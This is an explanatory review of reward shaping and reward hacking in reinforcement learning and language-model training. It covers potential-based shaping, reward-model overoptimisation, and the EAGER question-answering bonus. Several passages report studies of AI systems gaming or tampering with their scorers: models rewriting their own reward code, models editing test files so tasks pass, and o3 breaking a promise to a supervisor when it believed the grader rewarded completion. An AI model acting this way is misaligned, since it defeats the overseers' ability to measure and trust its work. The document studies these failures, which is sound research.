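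Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to add almost any bonus without changing the best behaviour, provided that episodes end. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the bonuses as usual until the last step and then subtracts them all. To offset discounting, it multiplies each bonus it subtracts by 1/γ for every step since the agent received it, so the discounted total is exactly zero. EAGER's neutralisation uses a similar subtraction, but only after successful episodes.

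PBIM requires a bonus to depend only on what the agent has already done. Most curiosity rewards meet this condition, but empowerment rewards generally do not, because they measure how much influence the agent's future actions could have.

Forbes and colleagues also noticed that a stream of positive bonuses followed by one large penalty can teach the agent that the start of an episode is good and the end is bad, which is unhelpful if the goal is at the end. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus at each step, so neither the bonuses nor the final correction is consistently positive or negative.

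They tested this in a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a bonus that shrinks each time the agent revisits a place. In the setting where the bonus most often changed the optimal policy, the agent with normalised PBIM converged after 1.26 million training steps, and the agent with the plain bonus after 6.07 million. The PBIM agent then reached the goal in 51 steps on average, compared with 62 for the plain-bonus agent. Agents with no bonus or with unnormalised PBIM never learned the task reliably. But in the mildest setting, the plain-bonus agent converged slightly faster than the PBIM agent, after 1.46 million steps compared with 1.67 million.

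Generalised reward matching can subtract bonuses from the agent's reward before the last step of an episode. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) define a schedule that sets what share of each bonus to subtract at each step. The schedule must subtract every bonus in full by the end of the episode, but no part of a bonus before the agent has received it. Subtracting everything on the last step gives PBIM, and subtracting each bonus as soon as the agent receives it gives no shaping. Forbes and colleagues proved that every potential-based method that preserves the optimal policies has an equivalent schedule.

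The longer the delay before a bonus is cancelled, the larger the penalty needed to cancel it. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a final penalty of about 2,300. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports the effect in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents depend on curiosity to find any. PBIM never scored a point, though each version was run only once. Matching worked best with a delay of a single step, but even then it scored less than random network distillation, the curiosity reward it was meant to stop from changing the best behaviour.

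### Bonuses that depend on the action

An adviser may want to reward particular actions, such as moving right. The potential then depends on the action as well as the state, so it no longer shifts the value of every action by the same amount. The agent has to add the potential back to each action's value before comparing actions.

A 2015 method called dynamic potential-based advice learned a potential from arbitrary advice during training. Its inventors argued that they could ignore the correction if the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that the required correction is the current potential, not the initial one, so starting at zero gives no guarantee after the first step. On a four-square grid, an agent using the method with bad advice failed to learn the shortest route. With the proper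 correction, the agent learned the route, but good advice now slowed its learning because the potential had changed since the agent received the rewards based on it.

Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, which does not change the reward. The agent learns the value of each action for the task and, separately, its value according to the advice. It chooses actions using a weighted combination of the two, and the weight on the advice falls to zero before training ends. With good advice, PIES sped up learning in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. On the four-square grid it also recovered from bad advice, but Behboudian and colleagues had matched the fading schedule to the quality of the advice, removing bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice can't choose the schedule this way.

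*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* adapted PIES to fade out the curiosity reward over the first half of training in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the curiosity reward approached zero and never recovered.

The alternative proposed there, ADOPS, keeps the curiosity reward and changes it only where it would change which action is preferable. It uses two learned estimates, one of future task reward and one of future curiosity reward. Suppose the current policy chooses left and right equally often. Left has an estimated task value of 0.8 and a curiosity value of 0.1, for a total of 0.9. Right has 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 1.1, so it has the higher total even though it is worse for the task. The policy's average total is 1.0, so ADOPS lowers the curiosity reward for right until right's total is just below 1.0, and raises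 it for left until left's total reaches 1.0. Left is then preferable, as it is for the task alone.

ADOPS goes beyond potential-based shaping because it lets the curiosity return depend on the agent's actions. This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, which concerns rewards fixed in advance for any task, whereas ADOPS uses estimates of value in the task at hand. The proof of its guarantee assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve.

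Both estimates are poor early in training, so one version introduces the correction gradually. This version performed best in the Montezuma's Revenge tests and beat uncorrected curiosity by a statistically significant margin over 20 runs.

### Potentials over the agent's whole experience

Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling bonuses that measure information at the end of an episode, because an agent that has explored half a maze still knows what it found when the next episode begins. They instead let the potential depend on everything the agent has observed since training started.

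Lidayan and colleagues treat learning as a decision problem. The state consists of the agent's physical situation plus its entire history, and a policy for this larger problem is a complete learning algorithm, since it determines how the agent acts after any sequence of experiences. The best policy is the algorithm that collects the most reward while it is still learning, on average over a range of possible tasks. They proved that an added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best algorithm if and only if it equals γφ(new history) − φ(old history) for some potential φ.

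This applies to meta-learning, where an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues gave an agent ten pulls on two slot-machine arms. One arm paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%, but the agent did not know which was which. Without an added reward, the outer process gradually found agents that did not waste pulls on exploring. Lidayan and colleagues sped this up with a potential that counted pulls of the first arm to pay out. When they used the same count directly as a bonus, the outer process settled on an agent that stuck with the first arm to pay out, even when it was the 10% arm.

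In ordinary reinforcement learning, the shaping rewards still telescope within an episode, but the final potential depends on what the agent learned along the way, so some policies can gain from it. Lidayan and colleagues therefore also require the potential to be bounded and never to fall during training. The potential can then rise by only a limited total amount, so the remaining increases eventually become too small to matter, and for any margin ε there is a point in training after which the best policy under the shaped reward is within ε of optimal for the task. They also show how to rebuild curiosity in this form so that a noisy television cannot provide endless reward.

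One experiment tested three rewards in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car has to reverse up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The car loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

- A bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to swing high early on, but it eventually learned to avoid the goal, because arriving ended the supply of bonuses.
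- The same distance used as an ordinary potential removed that incentive but did not help the agent learn. Lidayan and colleagues suspect that this was because every roll back downhill cost it the reward it had just gained.
- A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed to ignore lucky swings, led the agent to the goal sooner without the unwanted behaviour.

### What policy invariance does not guarantee

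In Mountain Car, the ordinary potential left the best behaviour unchanged but was useless. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* notes that the theorem determines where training should end up but not how quickly it gets there, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. For example, in a corridor of limited length, a designer could mistakenly set the potential to plus ten times the distance from the goal. The robot's first step towards the goal would then earn a reward of −10.4, and a step away would earn 9.4. Over the whole future, walking to the goal would still earn 9.61 more than every failure, but the robot could learn this only after reaching the goal despite immediate rewards that strongly favour moving away.

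Invariance also guarantees little about behaviour before training converges. PBIM relies on the agent responding to bonuses that are worthless in the long run because PBIM later cancels them. Forbes and colleagues explain that the late cancellation makes it hard for the agent to discover that the bonuses are worthless, which gives them time to guide it. PBIM can slow learning if the agent discovers this too soon, and the finished policy may still pursue bonuses if training stops before the agent discovers it. A guarantee about optimal policies is of limited use in a game as hard as Montezuma's Revenge, where agents may never come close to an optimal policy.

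Finally, the theorem keeps the best behaviour under the task reward unchanged even when that reward is flawed. OpenAI's racing boat circled a lagoon because the game's own score rewarded this more than finishing the race. A potential that rose with progress around the course might have helped the boat find the finish line during training, but circling would have kept exactly the same advantage over finishing.

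## How do agents exploit a learned scorer?

Potential-based shaping keeps added bonuses from changing which policies are optimal under the task reward, but developers still have to supply that reward. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a sound argument, so developers often train a second neural network, called a reward model, to estimate how good an answer is. Like EAGER's question-answering network, a reward model makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

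### How a reward model learns

The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, together with a person's choice of the better one. The reward model R gives each answer a number, and training reduces

loss = −ln σ(R(better) − R(worse))

where σ converts any number into a probability. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that this loss constrains only the differences between scores, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. For problems with a known solution, the network can instead learn to predict whether an answer is correct.

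Selecting for high scores favours both good answers and overrated ones. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average then have an expected true quality only 1 point above average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general rule that the share of a score gain that reflects real quality equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score.

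In this simple model, quality lags behind the score but never falls. It can fall only if the errors behave differently than assumed here. One likely reason they would is that the policy changes during training. The reward model learned from an earlier policy's answers, and the new policy writes answers unlike any of them.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this effect, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

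They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged, writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed

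R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects the early gain, β reflects how quickly over-optimisation eats into it, and the original model's score is zero. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who sees only the proxy has no sign that the answers are getting worse.

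Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model as a safeguard, but it only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

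One finding seems to contradict the idea that stronger learners exploit a flawed reward more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, and both policies were GPT-3 models that wrote short answers and could not run code or read files, so the finding is weak evidence about current agents.

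The gold score was also a network's output, so the curve shows how one model's scores diverge from another's. More recently, Liu and colleagues concluded that many reward models still generalise poorly to new subjects, difficulty levels and reasoning formats, and that accuracy on standard tests may not predict how well a reward model works in training.

### Scoring each step of an answer

A reward model that scores only finished answers still gives sparse rewards. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, given the steps before it, which can show where a solution went wrong. Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are often better than whole-answer scorers at choosing among finished solutions. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where they can lead to severe reward hacking.

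An agent can exploit a learned scorer even when the scorer makes no mistakes. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Jiaxuan Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward for a correct final answer plus learned rewards. Some of the learned rewards made the results worse than the reward for correctness alone. The designers had added up the scores for each step, so the models could get more reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps.

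Suppose a model is asked what 12 boxes of 6 pens cost at $2 a pen. A correct solution has three steps: 12 × 6 = 72 pens, 72 × 2 = 144, and the answer is $144. The scorer gives these steps 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, but would give the second step 0.1 if it were wrong. The model can pad the correct or the incorrect solution with five restatements, such as "so there are 72 pens", each scoring 0.95.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Sum after Clip | Minimum |
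|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps | 2.40 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Correct, with five restatements | 7.15 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, with five restatements | 6.55 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

Under the plain sum, the padded wrong solution gets almost three times as much reward as the short correct one. It would still get more if a correct final answer added a reward of 1.

Clip, one of two fixes that Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues proposed, replaces each step's score r with min(r − η, 0). The table uses a threshold η of 0.8. A step that scores at or above the threshold gets a reward of zero and a weaker step gets a negative reward, so an agent can no longer raise its total reward by adding steps.

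The other fix, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The sum telescopes, as it does with a potential, so the total from any step onwards is that step's score. (The last step gets no step reward, because the final-answer reward covers it.) In the example, the correct second step has a return of 0.7 from the scorer however much padding follows it. Delta alone might still favour easy steps, since a restatement scores 0.95 and a real calculation 0.7. Applying Clip first removes most of that difference.

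In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to summing the step scores, and they replace the sum with a minimum. Each step's value becomes the lowest score among that step and those after it. In the unpadded wrong solution, with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the sum gives the three steps values of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The first step gets the highest value mainly because the most steps follow it. The minimum gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which marks down both the faulty step and the correct step before it.

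In their experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. Models trained with the minimum performed about as well as models trained on checkable answers, in 30% of the training steps. Adding checkable answers for a tenth of the problems reduced hacking further.

Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step also has a weakness, because one unfair score can give a good solution a low total score. If the scorer wrongly marks down 5% of sound steps, a flawless 3-step solution has a 14% chance of getting at least one bad mark, and a flawless 20-step solution has a 64% chance. This rewards the model for writing fewer, larger steps, which are harder to check.

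### When the model judges its own answers

A developer can also use a language model to grade answers, including the model being trained. In that case, the policy and scorer share weights, so every update changes both. A separate reward model's errors stay the same during training, so a developer can in principle find and correct them. When a model grades its own answers, its grading errors change as it trains. They are also likely to match its errors in answering, because whatever leads the model to write a false claim may also lead it to approve that claim.

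But the judge can also get better. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 write several answers to each prompt and grade them out of five. They trained it to prefer its highest-graded answers to its lowest-graded ones, then repeated the process with the improved model. Over two such rounds, the share of its answers preferred to those of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo relied on a type of automatic judge known to favour long answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from padding that both judges scored highly.

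*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on rewards it gave itself. After each answer, a program asked the model what reward from 0 to 9 it would give, without providing any criteria. The model had no direct incentive to inflate its ratings, because the rating reply earned reward only for naming a valid number. All 60 training runs started with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and one described its answer as "a full Band 10/10".

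GRPO helps to explain this because it compares answers within a group, so a model that gives itself 9 every time learns nothing. Anything that happens to raise the rating in an early group becomes more common, and nothing outside the model corrects it. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and a model this small may be unusually easy to destabilize.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to stabilize a self-trained judge by using its past labels to help set each new one. The judge compares two answers eight times, and a program averages the verdicts, counting −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second. The program then adds the average of the labels from earlier rounds. If the current verdicts average −0.2 and the past labels average 0.5, the total is 0.3, so the second answer is still preferred. Each verdict receives a reward of +1 if it agrees with this label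 and −1 if it doesn't.

The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five tests of judging from 70.9 to 73.5. Reinforcement learning on human labels reached 72.5, and a reward based only on the majority of current verdicts reached 71.7. The memory slows drift, but it would also preserve a mistake that the judge made consistently from the start. The method depends on the original model being right more often than not.

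### Altering the scorer or what it sees

Besides finding answers that the scorer overrates, an agent could interfere with the scoring itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these cases using causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what.

Suppose a camera and a reward program score the ball-and-box task. The robot's action changes the ball's position, the camera records it, and the program computes a reward from the image according to its settings. A robot that puts the ball where the program mistakes it for being next to the box exploits an error, but it still affects the reward only through the ball's position, as the designer intended. A robot that holds a photograph of the finished task in front of the camera changes the image directly, which Everitt and colleagues call tampering with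 the input. If the robot changes the program's settings so that every image earns the maximum reward, it is tampering with the reward function.

One proposal is for an agent to evaluate its plans with its current reward function, even for a future in which that function has changed. A plan to rewrite the reward program then gains nothing, because the ball stays where it was. The proposal does not prevent the agent from doctoring the image, which the current program would still reward. It also assumes that the agent plans with an explicit reward function. GRPO instead makes any rewarded behavior more likely, including an edit to the program if one happened to succeed.

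Language models that can edit files have already tampered with their reward code in experiments. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on increasingly serious kinds of gaming, starting with flattery, then gave it access to a copy of its own reward code, which it had never been trained to edit. The model rewrote the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. The rate was tiny, but training on milder gaming had led to tampering.

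Models learn to exploit a scorer far more readily when they are trained directly against it. The nonprofit Redwood Research trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks scored by test programs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that both models learned to modify the test files instead of solving the tasks.

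The boundary between gaming a scorer and tampering with it is less clear when the scorer is a model that grades text. An answer that declares itself worth 10 out of 10 is submitted as normal input, but the declaration is meant to influence the judge and doesn't improve the answer. If the policy and judge share weights, the agent's behaviour can also change the scorer through ordinary training, without any unauthorised access.

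### Do models learn to side with their grader?

An agent can exploit a scorer without representing it. The robot that kept picking up the ball, for example, did not need to represent the source of its reward. But a capable language model may learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

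A model that acts to get a high score from its grader is hard to distinguish from one that acts to help its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. In tests aimed at this behaviour, two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but chose actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't reliably reveal the behaviour either, because a model may recognise the test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

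They therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about two fictional worlds. In the first, OpenAI's automatic grader scores list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, higher than loops, while users prefer loops. In the second, the reverse is true. They trained one copy of the model on each world's documents and compared the code that the two copies wrote. If both copies follow the grader, the first uses list comprehensions much more often than the second, so the gap between them is large and positive.

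The documents had to describe both parties. In early experiments, when the documents described only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and switched to comprehensions.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the gaps showed whom each version was trained to please. They did, except for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

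They then tested four stages of a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or fictional European law grew during training. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so the later versions were not simply quicker to adopt anything they read. The increase was clear in short Python problems, but results were mixed in longer programming exercises.

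Another experiment tested a more consequential choice than loops or quotation marks, between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not complete the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It did so 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants completion. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading anything as it did in the 87% case, so the documents did not teach it to deceive, but they made it more likely to stop when they said the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

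Redwood's two models provided an independent check because Højmark and colleagues had not trained them. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the ordinary version and only 15 for the trained one. Redwood had already noticed that the Kimi model picked up the habit of editing tests less strongly.

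The o3 result comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks. The extra training may have changed more than the intended belief, although the documents never showed a model acting on anyone's preferences. The method also needed a lot of adjustment, and Højmark and colleagues warn that if it finds nothing in a new model, the documents may be at fault.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on Olmo. Either way, the o3 finding doesn't yet support a general rule about reinforcement learning.

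### Why the trait might spread

If some training runs do produce reward-seeking, it would help to know which features of the training cause it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers tested the framework on a range of training set-ups and models.

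*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a model could pass each kind of task either with a trick specific to it or by working out what the grader checks. If all the training uses one kind of task, both approaches get the same amount of practice. With 100 kinds, each trick gets a hundredth of the practice, while reasoning about the grader can earn reward in all of them. That reasoning can then become more common than the tricks, even if it was much rarer at the start.

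When the essay's model is plotted with task variety against the initial probability of reward-seeking, both on logarithmic axes, a roughly straight line separates the training runs in which reward-seeking ends up dominant from those in which it does not. Multiplying task variety by a roughly fixed factor therefore offsets each tenfold drop in that probability.

But trying to do what the user wants also works across most tasks, so variety should favour that habit over narrow tricks too. Whether the model learns this habit or learns to please the grader depends on how often the grader rewards something the user would not want, and on how common each habit was initially. More varied tasks favour neither habit if the grader is always right, because both earn full reward. If the grader is often wrong, variety gives the model more chances to learn to please the grader rather than the user.

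## Can an agent be rewarded for answering its own questions about its task?

A policy can inflate a grader's single overall score in many ways. A narrower method is to ask questions with known answers and reward the policy when its work contains the information needed to answer them. EAGER applies this method to a robot that follows instructions. The method came from research on summaries, and by 2026 developers were using it to train models that describe images, videos and sounds.

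### Testing a summary with questions

A good summary lets a reader answer questions about an article without reading it. Some automatic metrics for summaries are based on this idea. One program writes questions about the article, another tries to answer them from the summary alone, and the score is the share of correct answers. Carta and colleagues took inspiration from QuestEval, a 2021 metric of this kind that needs no human-written summary for comparison.

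Other researchers had already used such scores as rewards. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) describes a system that selects passages from a document and earns a reward when they are enough to answer important questions. The questions came from human-written abstracts and were meant to require more than general knowledge. *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019) combined a similar reward with terms for fluency, adequacy and length.

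The closest forerunner of EAGER, *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021), uses blanks as its questions. It removes the 15 most characteristic words from a news article, wherever they occur, and has a network fill in the blanks with the help of a summary. Without a summary, the network still filled in a third of the blanks correctly, because it could guess them from the rest of the article. If "Chile" is visible and the blank comes near the word "capital", "Santiago" is a good guess. *The Summary Loop* therefore rewards the summariser only for the improvement over an empty summary.

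This did not stop the summariser from gaming the reward. It repeated phrases, broke off in mid-sentence and sometimes used the same sentence template for every article, such as "X talks with Y about the Z". A template filled with the right names helps to fill in the blanks, so it still earns reward after the guessable share is subtracted. Laban and colleagues added a fixed penalty for each of these behaviours. They also froze the network that filled in the blanks, because it and the summariser might "coordinate and cheat" if both kept learning together.

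### How EAGER rewards the robot

EAGER replaces the article with the instruction and the summary with the robot's behaviour. The robot has done well if an observer could reconstruct the instruction by watching it.

At the start of an episode, a program masks each noun and adjective of the instruction in turn. "Put the red ball next to the blue box" becomes four questions, one of which is the same sentence with a blank instead of "red". After every step, a question-answering network receives each open question together with everything the robot has observed and done so far. It gives a probability to every possible answer, including a special "no_answer". If the most probable answer is the masked word, the robot gets a bonus and the program removes the question from the list. The total bonus at step t is

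b_t = λ Σ p(q, t)

where the sum covers the questions that the network answers correctly at that step, p(q, t) is the probability it gives to the right word, and λ sets the size of the bonuses. If λ is 0.1 and the network recovers "red" with probability 0.8 when the robot picks up the ball, the robot earns 0.08.

The robot gets no bonus when the network is confident in a wrong answer, since the right answer comes from the instruction. Carta and colleagues made the bonus proportional to confidence to favour simple, direct behaviour, reasoning that a rambling trajectory would be harder for the network to interpret. But the robot receives the bonus as soon as the right word is the most probable answer, even if its probability is only 0.4, and cannot get more for that question by making its purpose clearer later. In principle, a robot could therefore get a larger bonus by staying hard to interpret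 until it makes a decisive move.

When the robot completes the instruction, EAGER takes all the bonuses back. The reward at the final step N becomes

r′_N = r_N − Σ b_t γ^(t−N)

As in potential-based intrinsic motivation, the deduction grows with the delay since the bonus, to offset discounting. If the robot finishes on the twelfth step, the deduction for a bonus of 0.08 on the fifth step is about 0.086. This deduction, called neutralisation, therefore gives a successful episode the same return as it would have without bonuses. A failed episode keeps its bonuses.

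### The limit on the size of the bonus

Neutralisation comes from *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), an earlier method for the same simulated world. *ELLA* rewards a robot for completing simpler instructions that help with the main one, such as "go to the red ball". One network detects when the robot has completed a simple instruction, after being trained beforehand on about 15,000 positive and negative examples of each. A second network learns during training which simple instructions matter for each task, by finding those completed in every successful attempt. A person still has to choose the family of simple instructions, whereas EAGER uses the words of the main instruction instead.

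Mirchandani and colleagues considered taking the bonuses back after failures too. They decided against it because every failed episode would then have a return of zero, and the robot might lose the guidance that the bonuses were meant to give. But if failures keep their bonuses, those bonuses must be too small to compete with success. EAGER's version of the limit is

λ < γ^H r_H / k

where H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the reward for finishing on the very last one, and k is the number of questions. Even if the network answered every question at once with full confidence, the robot would then collect less than the return from the slowest possible success.

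For the put-next-to task in a single room, H is 128 and k is 4. Carta and colleagues multiplied all task rewards by 20, so finishing on the last step earns 2, or about 0.55 after discounting. The limit on λ is therefore about 0.14.

They used 2.4, which is 17 times as much. They assumed that a trained robot would need at most 40 steps, and a success at step 40 is still worth about 9.6 after discounting. A larger λ speeds up learning, but it also removes the protection for any robot that takes longer than assumed. Both papers recommend this kind of relaxation when the designer knows roughly how long the task takes.

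The table gives the final-step reward for a robot that completes the task after collecting all four bonuses. It assumes the worst case, in which the network answered every question at step 20 with full confidence. If the robot runs out of time instead, it earns zero at that step.

| Step at which the robot finishes | Task reward | Final reward with λ = 0.138 | Final reward with λ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
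| 30 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 11.6 | 10.7 | −2.8 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 4.7 | −15.5 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −26.4 |

Under the strict limit, the robot always gains reward by finishing the task. With the larger value, this robot would do better to leave the ball where it is from about step 50 onwards, because completing the task triggers the deduction. The learning curves show no sign that robots learned to do this, perhaps because the network rarely answers all four questions so long before the end. An optimal policy would not be affected, since the hand-written bot needs only about 12 steps on average.

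### What the BabyAI experiments found

Carta and colleagues tested EAGER on four BabyAI tasks: putting one object next to another in one room, doing the same in two rooms, unlocking a door with the matching key, and carrying out two instructions in a given order. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained four robots per method, each from a different random seed. They compared EAGER against PPO alone, ELLA, and RIDE, a curiosity method that rewards actions that change the robot's learned representation of its surroundings.

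The question-answering network learned from 7,500 demonstrations of each of four types of task, all performed by BabyAI's hand-written bot. A robot trained to imitate these demonstrations never completed the put-next-to task, which takes at least 244,000 demonstrations to learn by imitation, according to the BabyAI benchmark. Learning to recognise a completed task seems to need much less data than learning to carry one out.

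EAGER did better than ELLA on the put-next-to and unlocking tasks. On unlocking, its final average reward was 0.8903, compared with 0.8765 for ELLA, 0.8761 for RIDE and 0.8747 for PPO alone. If all the agents opened the door every time, EAGER finished about two steps sooner per episode than ELLA.

Carta and colleagues report a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻³¹ for this difference, but that overstates the evidence. The standard deviation was 0.011 for EAGER and 0.0006 for ELLA. If these describe variation between the four runs, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.09. A p-value as small as theirs requires far more than four data points per method. The data points presumably came from within the same runs, so they are not independent evidence of how an agent trained in a fifth run would perform.

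The task with two instructions has over 1.5 million possible combinations. EAGER started more slowly than ELLA on this task because the network answered "no_answer" for most of the early, clumsy trajectories, so the agent earned few bonuses. EAGER later overtook ELLA, mainly on combinations that involved putting one object next to another.

Two ablations on the put-next-to task support the design. The robot learned more slowly without the "no_answer" option, and also when every correct answer earned the same bonus regardless of confidence.

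### Can the robot collect the bonuses without doing the task?

Carta and colleagues argue that training the network on successful trajectories "prevents reward hacking". They say that if the robot completes pieces of the task without a meaningful trajectory, the network will output "no_answer" and the robot will get no reward.

Masked words are easy to guess. If the only box in the room is red, the network can answer a question about the box's colour by elimination. If the instruction is "pick up the red ball, then pick up the red ball again", masking the first "red" leaves the second one visible. To discourage guessing, Carta and colleagues paired some trajectories with questions from a different instruction and taught the network to respond "no_answer". In one example, the robot puts a red box next to a blue ball, but the question is about a red object next to a blue key. They kept more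 of the pairs in which the two instructions shared many words, since these are the hardest to tell apart.

In all these examples the robot completes the wrong task, so none shows it attempting the right task and failing. To widen the range of demonstrations, Carta and colleagues replaced some of the bot's actions with random ones, but they discarded every episode in which the bot then failed. The network therefore never learned to output "no_answer" when a robot visits the ball and the box but leaves them apart, behaviour that a bonus for answers might encourage.

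They then checked a hundred trajectories in which the network could have guessed and found none in which it guessed correctly from the start. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. On the longest task, the robot trained for more than a million episodes, so even a much lower rate would give the learning algorithm thousands of lucky guesses to reinforce. The check also covered only guesses at the start of an episode, but the network answers every open question again after each step.

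Another measurement suggests that guessing later on is common. The network learned only from complete trajectories but has to answer from partial ones. In a hundred put-next-to episodes, once the network had stopped answering "no_answer", it needed an average of 4.37 attempts to get the first adjective right and 1.25 to get the last noun right. BabyAI has six colours, so picking one at random each time would take six attempts on average. A wrong answer carries no penalty and leaves the question open, so a network that keeps changing its answer will eventually earn the robot a reward.

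The network does not have to be very accurate for EAGER to work. Robots learned at similar speeds as long as the network had answered more than 56% of test questions correctly after its own training. Below that level, the network gave more bonuses early on, many for answers that were right by chance, and the robot learned more slowly. The robot's success rate rose at first and then fell. Carta and colleagues explain that the bonuses initially drew the robot towards paths on which the network answered correctly, until the task reward took over. This is the closest their experiments came to showing a robot gaming the network. Because the 56% threshold only measures how much average error the method tolerates, it doesn't show how much a robot could gain by seeking out the errors.

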